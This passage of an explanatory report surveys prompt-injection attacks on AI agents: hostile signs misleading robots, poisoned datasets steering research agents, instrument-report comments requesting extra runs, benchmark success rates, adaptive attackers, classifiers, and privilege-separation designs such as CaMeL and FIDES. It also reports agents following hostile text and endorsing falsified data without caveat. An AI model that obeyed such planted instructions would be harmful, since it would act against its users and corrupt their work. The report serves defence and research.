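The malicious instructor did a lot of damage, and the monitor undid most of it. But more than half of the tool calls were unsafe without any attacker, and about half were still unsafe with the monitor on. The human and automatic assessments are also hard to reconcile, because people judged 70.6 percent of the sampled tasks both safe and correct, while the automatic check passed only 43.3 percent of calls as safe. The automatic rules may be stricter than a working scientist, or the sampled tasks may have been easier.

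The test also differs from indirect prompt injection because the malicious instructor addressed the agent directly, more like a hostile user or colleague than like instructions hidden in a file. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. The researchers acknowledge that a simulation can miss details that matter in a real laboratory.

Retrieved documents can also influence scientific agents. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that content retrieved by a chemistry agent redirected the agent's experimental plan.

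### A real instrument without an attacker

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto let an agent operate a real instrument that separates a sample into its components and helps identify them by mass (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*). Chemists had prepared 28 small samples to find which conditions produced the most of a dye. The agent chose the order to measure them in, interpreted the results and flagged samples that had not transferred properly. For almost eight and a half hours, it worked without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.

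The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and software checks refused or deferred 12 of its requests, none of which involved an attack. Three were identical calls that the agent kept repeating, and three were for samples already in the queue. In one, the agent tried to use the instrument before a researcher had given it permission. The other five conflicted with existing work, for example because the queue was full.

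Ordinary software caught an agent's mistakes on a working instrument, which is encouraging. But it checked only whether a request was within the agreed limits and whether the instrument was free. It did not assess whether an experiment was hazardous, and it could not determine whether a permitted measurement was the one the researcher needed. The researchers never had to use the emergency stop, so they do not know how well it works in practice.

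### Robots that read signs

Researchers have attacked a real robot by placing text where its camera could see it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks using driving photographs, a drone simulator and a small robotic car in the corridors of a building at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The car sent camera images to a model that processes both images and text, then drove on or stopped according to the model's output.

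The researchers parked a second robotic vehicle in the car's path, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o chose to drive on 4.3 percent of the time with no sign present, 87.8 percent with a misleading printed sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5 percent with the sign off to the side. The open model InternVL made the same error 17.4 percent of the time without a sign, 54.3 percent with the sign on the vehicle, and 42.1 percent with it off to the side. These figures seem to count the models' decisions on photographs taken from the car's position, not collisions. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the signs also overrode the car's navigation in the corridors.

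In one response, GPT-4o recognised the risk of a collision but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

The result is most relevant to laboratories where an agent looks through a camera before it acts, as Claude did when aligning a laser under the Model Hardware Standard. It matters less for a machine that moves to fixed positions on a plate without reading anything. The attacker would also need to get text into the camera's view, which in most laboratories only staff or visitors could do.

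Laboratory robots may also be easier to defend than self-driving cars. Burbano and colleagues point out that a robot can check who wrote an instruction only if it deals with a known group of people. A self-driving car can't do this because it may need to obey a stranger directing traffic, but the people allowed to instruct a laboratory's robots are usually known.

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied a task closer to the physical work of a laboratory. They simulated a household robot that had to find, pick up and deliver an object, and placed printed stickers bearing the target object's name in the rooms. This is a form of data injection, since a sticker gives the robot false information about what it is looking at. The attack succeeded in 67.8 percent of the 59 tasks that counted, and the robot often picked up and delivered the wrong object. The robot stored the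 false name in its map of the room, so the mistake lasted after the sticker had left its view.

The figure is weak evidence of how often current robots would fail. The original robot used a detector that printed words do not affect, so the researchers added CLIP, an older image-recognition model known to be vulnerable to them. They also excluded most of the 1,199 available tasks, largely because the robot could rarely finish them even without an attack.

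Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested a robotic system run by several agents and found that hostile text could enter through what the system perceived, then spread between agents through the prompts they shared. Laboratories with several robots might face the same problem.

### What office benchmarks leave out

Most tests of agent safety use office work. *ShellBench* (2026) reviews several of them, including AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks cover banking, travel, office work and messaging. Others contain 356 workplace tasks, 375 web tasks and 150 desktop tasks. According to its descriptions, none of these tests involves a laboratory instrument or a job queue, so an agent that does well on them could still cause losses that they do not measure.

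One such loss is used-up material. Researchers can restore a simulated mailbox after every test, but they can't restore a sample that an instrument has consumed. An office benchmark would probably not distinguish a destructive retry, like the Genentech agent's, from a harmless one.

Agents can also waste computing time, which research groups usually receive as a fixed allocation on a cluster. Purdue RCAC, Purdue University's research computing centre, warns that an agent caught in a loop of resubmitting a failing job can use up an allocation in hours. LUMI says that agents might lack information about storage quotas and how the job queue is divided, so they may break rules without detecting it. NERSC, a US national computing centre, holds users responsible for the resources their agents use, so a researcher could be held responsible for jobs that an attacker caused an agent to submit. An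 attack success rate doesn't measure how much computing time is lost, because it counts an attack as one success whether it leads to one unwanted job or a thousand.

A false scientific result may be the hardest loss to notice, because the job finishes and the numbers look reasonable. In *False-science induction in autonomous scientific discovery*, Liang and Liu (2026) simulated how this could happen in a system that chooses its own experiments. They attached some archived measurements to the wrong samples. Every sample and measurement was still genuine, so checks on the overall range or average found nothing wrong.

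Because the values were only swapped between samples, the average of the whole archive stayed the same, but the averages for particular groups of samples changed. For example, if a quarter of a group's records receive values that are 40 points too high, the group's average rises by 10 points. The software then runs experiments on a group that wrongly appears promising.

In a test with archived protein data, the software chose 500 experiments from 45,520 candidates. Random choice would have put about three of them in the poor group. When the swaps consistently favoured that group, the software chose an average of 36 to 47 experiments from it, depending on the prediction model. The same number of random swaps had almost no effect. Liang and Liu modelled clerical errors rather than an attack, and used small prediction models rather than language-model agents to choose the experiments. Their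 study shows how a false record can waste experiments, but not how easily an outsider could create one.

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, provide the best measured evidence about recent agents. They altered public datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and wrote misleading descriptions for them. They then asked Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), Codex (GPT-5.5) and Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to research the topics, but didn't mention any dataset in their prompts. They kept the altered data in private repositories that they made look public to the agents.

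The agents retrieved the altered data in 84.2 percent of 450 runs and flagged the manipulation in only 6 percent. The final report supported the false conclusion without any caveat in 49.6 percent of runs. This rate was 31.3 percent for Codex, 55.3 percent for Claude Code and 62.0 percent for Gemini CLI. Even when the agents also found the genuine dataset, they sometimes criticised its methods and accepted the altered version.

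The study involved no instrument or job queue, and the agents searched with software that the researchers had built, so the rates might be different on the open web. But it tested a case that an office benchmark would miss, in which the altered data contained no order for the agent to obey and the agent did the kind of research its user had asked for.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a benchmark for a related problem, in which data-analysis agents receive plausible but false tool responses, such as a faulty unit conversion or a result attached to the wrong label. The benchmark mostly uses invented tables, with some queries about public data on penguins, cars and bicycle hire, so it does not cover instruments or shared computers.

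Checking where data came from seems to help. When Gyevnár and colleagues had the agents audit each dataset's origin and compare it with related data, no report fully supported the false conclusion. The agents still used the altered data in 40 percent of runs, but in those runs they either added caveats or did not reach the false conclusion. The researchers tested the audit on the same altered datasets as before, so an attacker who knew about the checks might evade them more often.

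## How often do attacks succeed, and how much do training and filtering help?

In a November 2026 test of models doing office work, attacks succeeded less than 3 percent of the time against the most resistant model and more than 90 percent of the time against the least resistant. Such results depend heavily on who wrote the attacks and how many tries the attackers had.

### How a test works

A tester gives an agent an ordinary task, plants an attack in something the agent will read, and checks whether the agent finished the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. To test the lunch agent, a researcher might build a simulated office with a mailbox and an ordering account, ask the agent to order lunch for thirty people, and add the line about doubling the order to the caterer's email. A program then checks the ordering account. If it contains an order for sixty, the attack succeeded.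 If it contains no order, the attack failed, but the agent also failed to complete its task.

If a benchmark didn't check whether the agent completed its task, an agent that refused to open any email would get a perfect score. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, therefore has three measures, which the agent company TinyFish lists in its newsletter. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes during one. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo began with 97 tasks and 629 security cases, according to *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It has more cases than tasks because the same task can appear with several attacks.

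AgentDojo is now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-5.2 already resisted nearly all of its published attacks.

Jiang and colleagues also object that older benchmarks mostly test one-step attacks. They built 644 cases in 28 simulated environments where the attack develops over a longer interaction. In one type, a shopping agent meant to find low prices reads a series of product descriptions that each look harmless but gradually shift it towards a particular brand. The agents they tested were highly susceptible, and defences designed for one-step attacks did not reliably help. Some cases have a hostile user instead of hostile content, so the results are not only about indirect prompt injection.

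### Current success rates

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* (November 2026) compares 22 models from many developers in a laboratory test. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and used software to add attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. One task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attackers' aims include stealing data, locking files for ransom and changing systems without permission.

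| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The same model can resist an attack on one run and follow it on the next, so PromptArmor used five runs. All 22 published rates are consistent with 210 results per model, in which case Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4 percent would represent five successful attacks. The margins of error for the two Gemini 4 models overlap, as do those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the order within each pair could be due to chance. The gap between any of these four models and Grok 4.5 is too large to be due to chance.

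PromptArmor sells AI security services and advertises that its attacks succeed more often against leading models than other benchmarks' attacks do, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work. A rate of 10 percent does not mean that one in ten hostile emails would succeed against Claude Fable 5.2 in an ordinary office. The choice of attacks probably distorts the rates more than it distorts the comparison between models, although attacks that happen to suit one developer's models could distort both.

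People can often find attacks that automated tests miss. The AI security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition in red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and the results were published in 2026. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots, programming agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen. An attack counted only if the agent both did something harmful and concealed it from the user.

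The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3 percent of the total. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Some attacks succeeded against every one of the 13 models, and the participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the competition ended.

Gray Swan worked with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers to build a benchmark from attacks that succeeded in its competitions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, gives results for a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. (A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model.) Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1 percent of cases after one attempt and 1.0 percent after 15. The rates after 15 attempts were 4.8 percent for Claude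 Opus 5, 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 percent for most other developers' models.

In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Its 2.87 percent failure rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.1 percent because the companies used different attacks. VentureBeat found that in spring 2026 Anthropic published results for four kinds of agent, with repeated attempts for several of them, while OpenAI published a single score on known attacks and Google published no injection results.

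Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no rigorous standard way to compare agents on prompt injection, and that nobody independently verifies the companies' own tests. Benchmarks by outside companies partly fill this gap, but their results can differ sharply. Single attempts almost never succeeded against Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, while a tenth of PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against its successor, Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 is unlikely to be a hundred times easier to attack, so most of the difference probably comes from the tests.

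### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1 percent success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63 percent. Cutting the rate to 0.1 percent lowers that chance to about 10 percent, but roughly 700 attempts would still give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once.

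Repeated attempts on one agent are not independent, because some tasks and tools make an agent much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78 percent by the eighth attempt. After 200 attempts, it was actually 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The attacker apparently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others.

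Suppose the success rate is 1 percent because the agent at one office in a hundred always doubles the lunch order, while the other 99 never do. An attacker who sends 100 emails to one randomly chosen office still has only a 1 percent chance of success, but sending one email to each of the hundred offices will double one order. Treating attempts as independent is therefore more reasonable for an attacker with many targets than for one who keeps trying the same target. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a particular victim.

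Attempts can also affect each other. An attacker who learns why one email failed can write another that is more likely to succeed, but somebody may also notice the failures and block the sender. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have a harder job than the ones in its tests, because they do not know exactly how a company has set up its agent and each attempt increases the risk of detection. That seems right for an attacker who has to email a well-monitored company. It is less reassuring if the attacker can buy the same product and practise on it privately, or if nobody at the company looks at failed attacks.

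### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train models to prioritize instructions according to their role labels. They give the model examples where instructions from the developer, the user and a tool response conflict, and reward it for following the higher-ranking source.

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train browser agents to resist prompt injection. Anthropic plants hostile instructions in simulated web content and rewards the model for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they sound urgent or official. The same method could teach the lunch agent not to change the size of the order because of a line in the caterer's email, even if that line sounds like a message from the manager.

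Unlike separate filters, this training is part of the model, so a company that connects the model to its own tools gets whatever resistance it has learned without installing anything. But the model has to identify an instruction's source correctly before it can rank the instruction, and Ye and colleagues found that models often mistake text that sounds like a user for text from the user. Training also can't include every future attack.

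Untrusted content seems to be the harder part for GPT-6 Sol. According to Cross, the model resisted 99.99 percent of direct attempts to override the instruction ranking and 97.13 percent of indirect injections, so it failed nearly 300 times as often on the indirect test. The indirect attacks may have been better. It is also plausible that they were harder to recognize, because a user's contradiction of the developer's rule is often easy to see, while the caterer's legitimate and hostile requests look much more alike.

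### Marking untrusted text

The software around an agent can also mark text from outside, as Microsoft's spotlighting does. The simplest method puts a marker before and after the caterer's email and tells the model to treat everything between them as information. An attacker may be able to imitate the closing marker, so some versions use an unpredictable one. Others change the text throughout, for example by putting the same symbol between all the words, so that every part of the email is marked as coming from outside.

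Marking is inexpensive and works with a model that the company can't retrain. But somebody has to mark outside text on every route by which it can arrive, as the Azure DevOps case shows. Even when all of it is marked, the model still has to decide which of the caterer's requests the manager wanted it to act on, and the marks don't identify them. Wang and colleagues found that defences working only on the text add little delay but don't protect robustly against sophisticated attacks.

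### Classifiers

Developers use classifiers at two points. An input classifier checks a tool response for text that resembles a planted instruction before the agent's model acts on it. An action classifier checks the tool call the agent is about to make and blocks it if it looks dangerous. In the office example, the input classifier would check the caterer's email and the action classifier would check the order.

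In a setting called auto mode, Anthropic combines input classifiers, which it calls "prompt injection probes", with an action classifier. An attack then has to get past both, but both may miss the same attack, because a planted request that looks like normal office work could seem harmless to each.

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 show how much the classifiers help. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with both models using extended reasoning.

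| Test | Fable 5.1, no safeguards | Fable 5.1, with safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Programming, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |

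The safeguards are the input classifiers alone, except in the browser test, which used auto mode. They cut attack success rates in programming by about three-quarters or more. They made no difference in the computer test, but so few attacks succeeded there (two out of 2,800 attempts for Fable 5.1) that they had almost no room to help.

Another safeguard had an unintended effect on the programming results. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes suspicious ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, it passed on about 64 percent of requests. Attacks succeeded only against Opus 4.8, and not in any of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been easier, since the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking. Still, a company using Fable 5.1 gets the older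 model too. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

The quality of a classifier matters too. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time without added safeguards, 7.6 percent with the old safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones.

Stricter classifiers stop more attacks but also block more harmless text. Taktile (2026), which makes decision software for financial companies, tests for this error with harmless text that resembles an attack. Its examples include a plastics business called "Injection Molding Specialists Inc." and a music label whose description contains the phrase "ignore previous balance disputes". A classifier that reacts to individual words might block both.

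False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare in most companies' ordinary text. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a classifier catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless emails. Out of 10,000 emails, it will flag about 100 harmless ones along with the one containing the attack. A reviewer who has already checked dozens of harmless emails may approve the malicious one without reading it properly. The company could make the classifier less sensitive, but then it would miss more attacks.

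Tests of Prompt Guard 2 showed that input classifiers are also little use against data injection. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds and found none that was secure, useful and fast at once. Some of the defences that restricted the agent's actions used up to three times as much computation as an unprotected agent.

### What happens when attackers adapt

A defence can do well against older attacks because its developer has seen them. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence, as a real attacker with enough time would.

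In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks in the laboratory to test 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 percent for most of the 12. Human red-teamers succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the fixed attacks used for comparison succeeded in none.

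The study is strong evidence that the original tests were too easy. The defences may still be useful, because an adaptive attack takes skill and effort that many attackers won't put into a target as minor as an office lunch. The study covered defences from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved since then.

Some of that improvement shows up in FrontierBreach, where the same attacks succeeded much less often against newer models from several developers. The success rate fell from 91.4 percent for Grok 4.5 to 33.3 percent for Grok 4.7, from 33.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and from 38.6 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to 15.2 percent for Muse Wonder. But it barely fell between Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 (from 39.0 to 37.1 percent), and it rose between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro (from 31.4 to 50.0 percent). A company therefore can't assume that an upgrade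 will make its agent safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test.

Developers have also started to publish adaptive tests of their own products. For programming agents, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained an earlier version on those scenarios against older Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. It trained a later, stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks.

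Switching from the earlier attacker to the stronger one raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68 to 90.93 percent without safeguards. With safeguards, the rate rose from 0.39 to 18.21 percent, and the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Opus 5 would have looked very secure if Anthropic had published only the results for the earlier attacker. Nasr and colleagues' finding still applies to at least one leading model from 2026, though the input classifiers now stop most of the attacks.

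Anthropic regards the stronger test as a stress test rather than a forecast, since a real attacker wouldn't get to train on the exact scenarios. To its credit, it will still use this attacker as its main programming benchmark from now on, even though the results look bad. The attack success rates with safeguards could be too low, because an attacker trained specifically against the classifiers might get past them more often.

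The browser test is less demanding. Its 0 percent result comes from ten attempts in each of 110 simulated environments, using attacks that Anthropic developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used on the new ones. The attacks sometimes succeeded when the safeguards were off, but nobody revised them after seeing how auto mode responded. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a determined attacker than about known attacks. Even for known attacks, no successes in 1,100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent, if the attempts were independent.

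Fixed benchmarks also get easier as they age. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder. The Fable 5.1 system card gives 4.8 percent for Opus 5 on an updated version with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8 to 6.5 percent. Both rates more than doubled within months, most likely because of the new attacks, though changes in the testing setup may explain part of the increase.

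### Are steady gains enough?

Some people think that prompt injection will become a manageable nuisance. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved it for browser agents, after attacks failed in all 129 scenarios Anthropic used at the time. There is a reasonable case for this view. Companies already rely on spam filters and fraud detection that make mistakes, and on employees who sometimes believe a forged invoice. Most of the hostile text that Google found on the web was crude. If models keep improving and classifiers catch most of the remaining attacks, attackers may decide that stealing passwords is easier.

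The opposing view is that a defence which works most of the time cannot be a security boundary, meaning a limit that holds whatever the attacker writes. An operating system that denies a program access to the billing file will deny every request. A model's resistance depends on the wording of the request, which the attacker chooses. TinyFish argues that success rates make good headlines but do not capture what happens when a real adversary studies the defence and gets around it. TinyFish has a commercial interest in agent software, but the results for Opus 5 against the two versions of Shade support its argument.

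Conventional security controls also fail. Cline's maintainers, for example, effectively set a permission wrongly when they let two jobs share their temporary files. But a programmer can find and correct such a mistake, then check that the same request no longer works. Retraining a model on a successful attack makes similar attacks less likely to succeed, but nobody can list which ones still work.

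Which view a company should act on depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. Suppose an office agent reads 200,000 messages from outsiders each year, one in 10,000 is hostile, and 1 percent of the hostile ones succeed. The company would then face about one successful attack every five years. The agent is well worth having at that rate if an attack only leads to an order for thirty extra lunches, but not if it could lead to a stolen customer database or a damaged instrument. Successful attacks would also be more frequent than this if attackers got better.

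The average attack success rate in a benchmark is least reliable for companies that are valuable targets. They attract attackers who are willing to make hundreds of attempts and will probably succeed more often than the average. Reducing the success rate from 10 percent to 1 percent prevents many incidents, so companies should prefer models and classifiers that achieve this. But it doesn't limit the damage from an attack that succeeds.

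Anthropic has published some of the most encouraging figures but does not treat them as a guarantee. It wrote in 2025 that even a 1 percent attack success rate was a "meaningful risk" for a browser agent. In its April 2026 post, it advised customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent, even when all safeguards are running. For instance, the lunch agent's ordering account could have a spending limit that no email can raise.

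## How does privilege separation work, and what does it cost?

Training and filtering make a model less likely to follow a hostile instruction. Privilege separation is meant to prevent harm when a model follows one anyway. It restricts the reading of untrusted content to a part of the system that can't take consequential actions, and leaves those actions to a part that doesn't read the content.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action that damages the system or its surroundings. They count the agent's answers as actions, since an answer might contain a link that leaks data or text that misleads another agent. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees,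 so they recommend agents that can do fewer things.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them.

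Suppose the office manager asks for a summary of the caterer's latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as VAR2. The privileged model instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the manager, without ever having read the email. If the email asks for twice as many lunches, the quarantined model may try to comply, but it cannot place an order.

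This works only if the quarantined model's free text never reaches the privileged model. Willison allows one exception, for answers such as "invoice" or "complaint" that the controller can check against a fixed list. The "dual-LLM" defence in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, breaks this rule because the quarantined model writes a cleaned-up summary for the privileged model to read. The quarantined model is told to leave out anything that looks like a command, so the defence is a filter, and an attacker who gains control of the quarantined model can still write to the privileged one. A company buying a "dual-model" product should therefore ask what passes between the models.

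Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection. Hostile text can still appear in the summary the user reads and might persuade them to paste private data into somebody else's website.

### CaMeL: a plan, labels and a check

The dual-model design also had a flaw that Willison missed. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model never receives the notes, so text in them can't change its plan. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

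Debenedetti and colleagues pointed this out in a March 2025 Google DeepMind paper and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains how the system works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It does this before the system opens any email or file, so no outsider's text can affect the program. Some steps of the program call tools, and others use a quarantined model to extract a value in a set format, such as an email address.

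A special interpreter then runs the program. It labels each value with where the value came from and who may read it. A value inherits the labels of whatever it came from, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy might always allow the program to read the latest email, but let it send email only to trusted addresses. If an address is unfamiliar, the software can ask the user.

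The attacker may still fool the quarantined model, but the check that follows doesn't use a model. This check is also more precise than a sandbox, which limits a program to certain files and connections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that allows email also allows an email full of stolen data, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from. The same paper criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow, and recommends a smaller language designed for security.

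The policies are CaMeL's weak point. Somebody has to write and maintain them, and if they require approval too often, users will start approving everything. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves say that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

### An example: repeating a failed run

Suppose an instrument measures twelve samples overnight and writes a report with each run's number, its status, and an optional comment from whoever submitted the sample. In the morning, a scientist asks an agent to read the report and repeat the failed run once. Run 7 failed. A visitor with a sample in the same batch has used the comment field to request extra runs.

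In a single-model agent, the software adds the whole report, including the comment, to the context, and the model that reads it also decides what to do. The model will probably request a repeat of run 7, but it may also request the visitor's runs. The software would submit those too, because the agent's account is allowed to submit runs and nothing checks them against the scientist's request.

In a separated agent, the planning model receives only the scientist's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a plan: fetch the report, have the quarantined model identify which run failed, submit that run once, and stop. The interpreter fetches the report and labels it as untrusted. The quarantined model reads it and returns a run number, which the interpreter accepts only if it matches one of the twelve runs in the instrument's own list. The interpreter takes the settings for the repeat from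 the saved record of the original run, so the report can't change them.

Before submitting the job, the interpreter checks that the run belongs to last night's batch, that the settings match the original ones, and that it has not already submitted a job for this request.

| Component | Does it see the report? | What can it pass on? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | No | The plan, which it finishes before the interpreter fetches the report |
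| Quarantined model | Yes, all of it | One run number from the list of twelve |
| Interpreter (ordinary software) | It stores the report but doesn't act on its wording | The run number with its label, and the saved settings |
| Policy check (ordinary software) | No | Permission for one job, or a refusal |

The visitor's request for extra runs reaches only the quarantined model, which can't submit anything. If that model puts the request into its answer, the interpreter rejects the answer because it isn't a run number. The plan also has no step that would submit a second job. If the planning model had mistakenly written a loop that kept submitting runs, the policy check would block every job after the first.

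A policy that accepted only trusted values would also refuse the repeat the scientist wanted, because the run number comes from an untrusted report. The policy has to make an exception for a value that the software has checked against a short list.

### When a permitted value is false

The run number can still be wrong. If the visitor's comment leads the quarantined model to identify run 9 as the failed run, the agent will repeat run 9. That run is in last night's batch, its settings match the original ones, and the agent submits it only once, so every check passes. The laboratory loses some of sample 9 and an hour on the instrument, and run 7 still needs to be repeated. The attacker has still changed what the instrument does, although one unwanted run is much better than an open-ended series of them.

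The scientist could close this gap by having the software read each run's status from the instrument's control system, so no model would need to interpret the report. But if the control system recorded the wrong run as failed, the separated agent would repeat that run, just as a single-model agent would.

A policy can also check the wrong value. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a particular shop. The agent looks up the price online, where hostile text makes it choose a larger amount. A policy that requires only the recipient to come from the user will allow the payment, because Joe is the right recipient. Choi and colleagues' data-injection tests, covered earlier, exploited such gaps.

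### Labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), handles cases in which an agent must make a decision based on untrusted data. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records how far to trust it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the lowest trust level among the sources, and only people allowed to read every source may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

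Under policies based on these labels, an agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and may send information only to people allowed to read it.

Under these policies, an ordinary agent that reads one untrusted email can't take a consequential action for the rest of the task, because its whole context becomes untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding the untrusted parts of a tool response in variables and leaving the trusted parts visible. For instance, the model might see an email's date and a variable name in place of its body. The model's context stays trusted, so it can still take consequential actions.

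Sometimes the main model needs to know what is in a variable. Suppose a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES has a quarantined model answer yes or no, then shows the main model the answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A policy can allow this because a yes or no carries only one bit, too little to contain an instruction. A choice between twelve run numbers carries less than four bits. The attacker can cause a false yes and invent the details of a meeting, but can't make the agent call a different tool.

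FIDES guarantees that the software will refuse any tool call that violates the policy, whatever the model does. The guarantee depends on the labels being correct and on the user's messages and the tool descriptions being trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against tool poisoning. FIDES also controls only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools an agent calls might still infer something about the private data that influenced those calls.

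### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build a restricted agent, including the dual-model design. CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern.

| Pattern | How it works | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Results influencing the agent | The model may pick the wrong action for the user's request |
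| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Extra tool calls | Hostile text can change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One document affecting how the agent reads the others | A document can get a false answer about itself |
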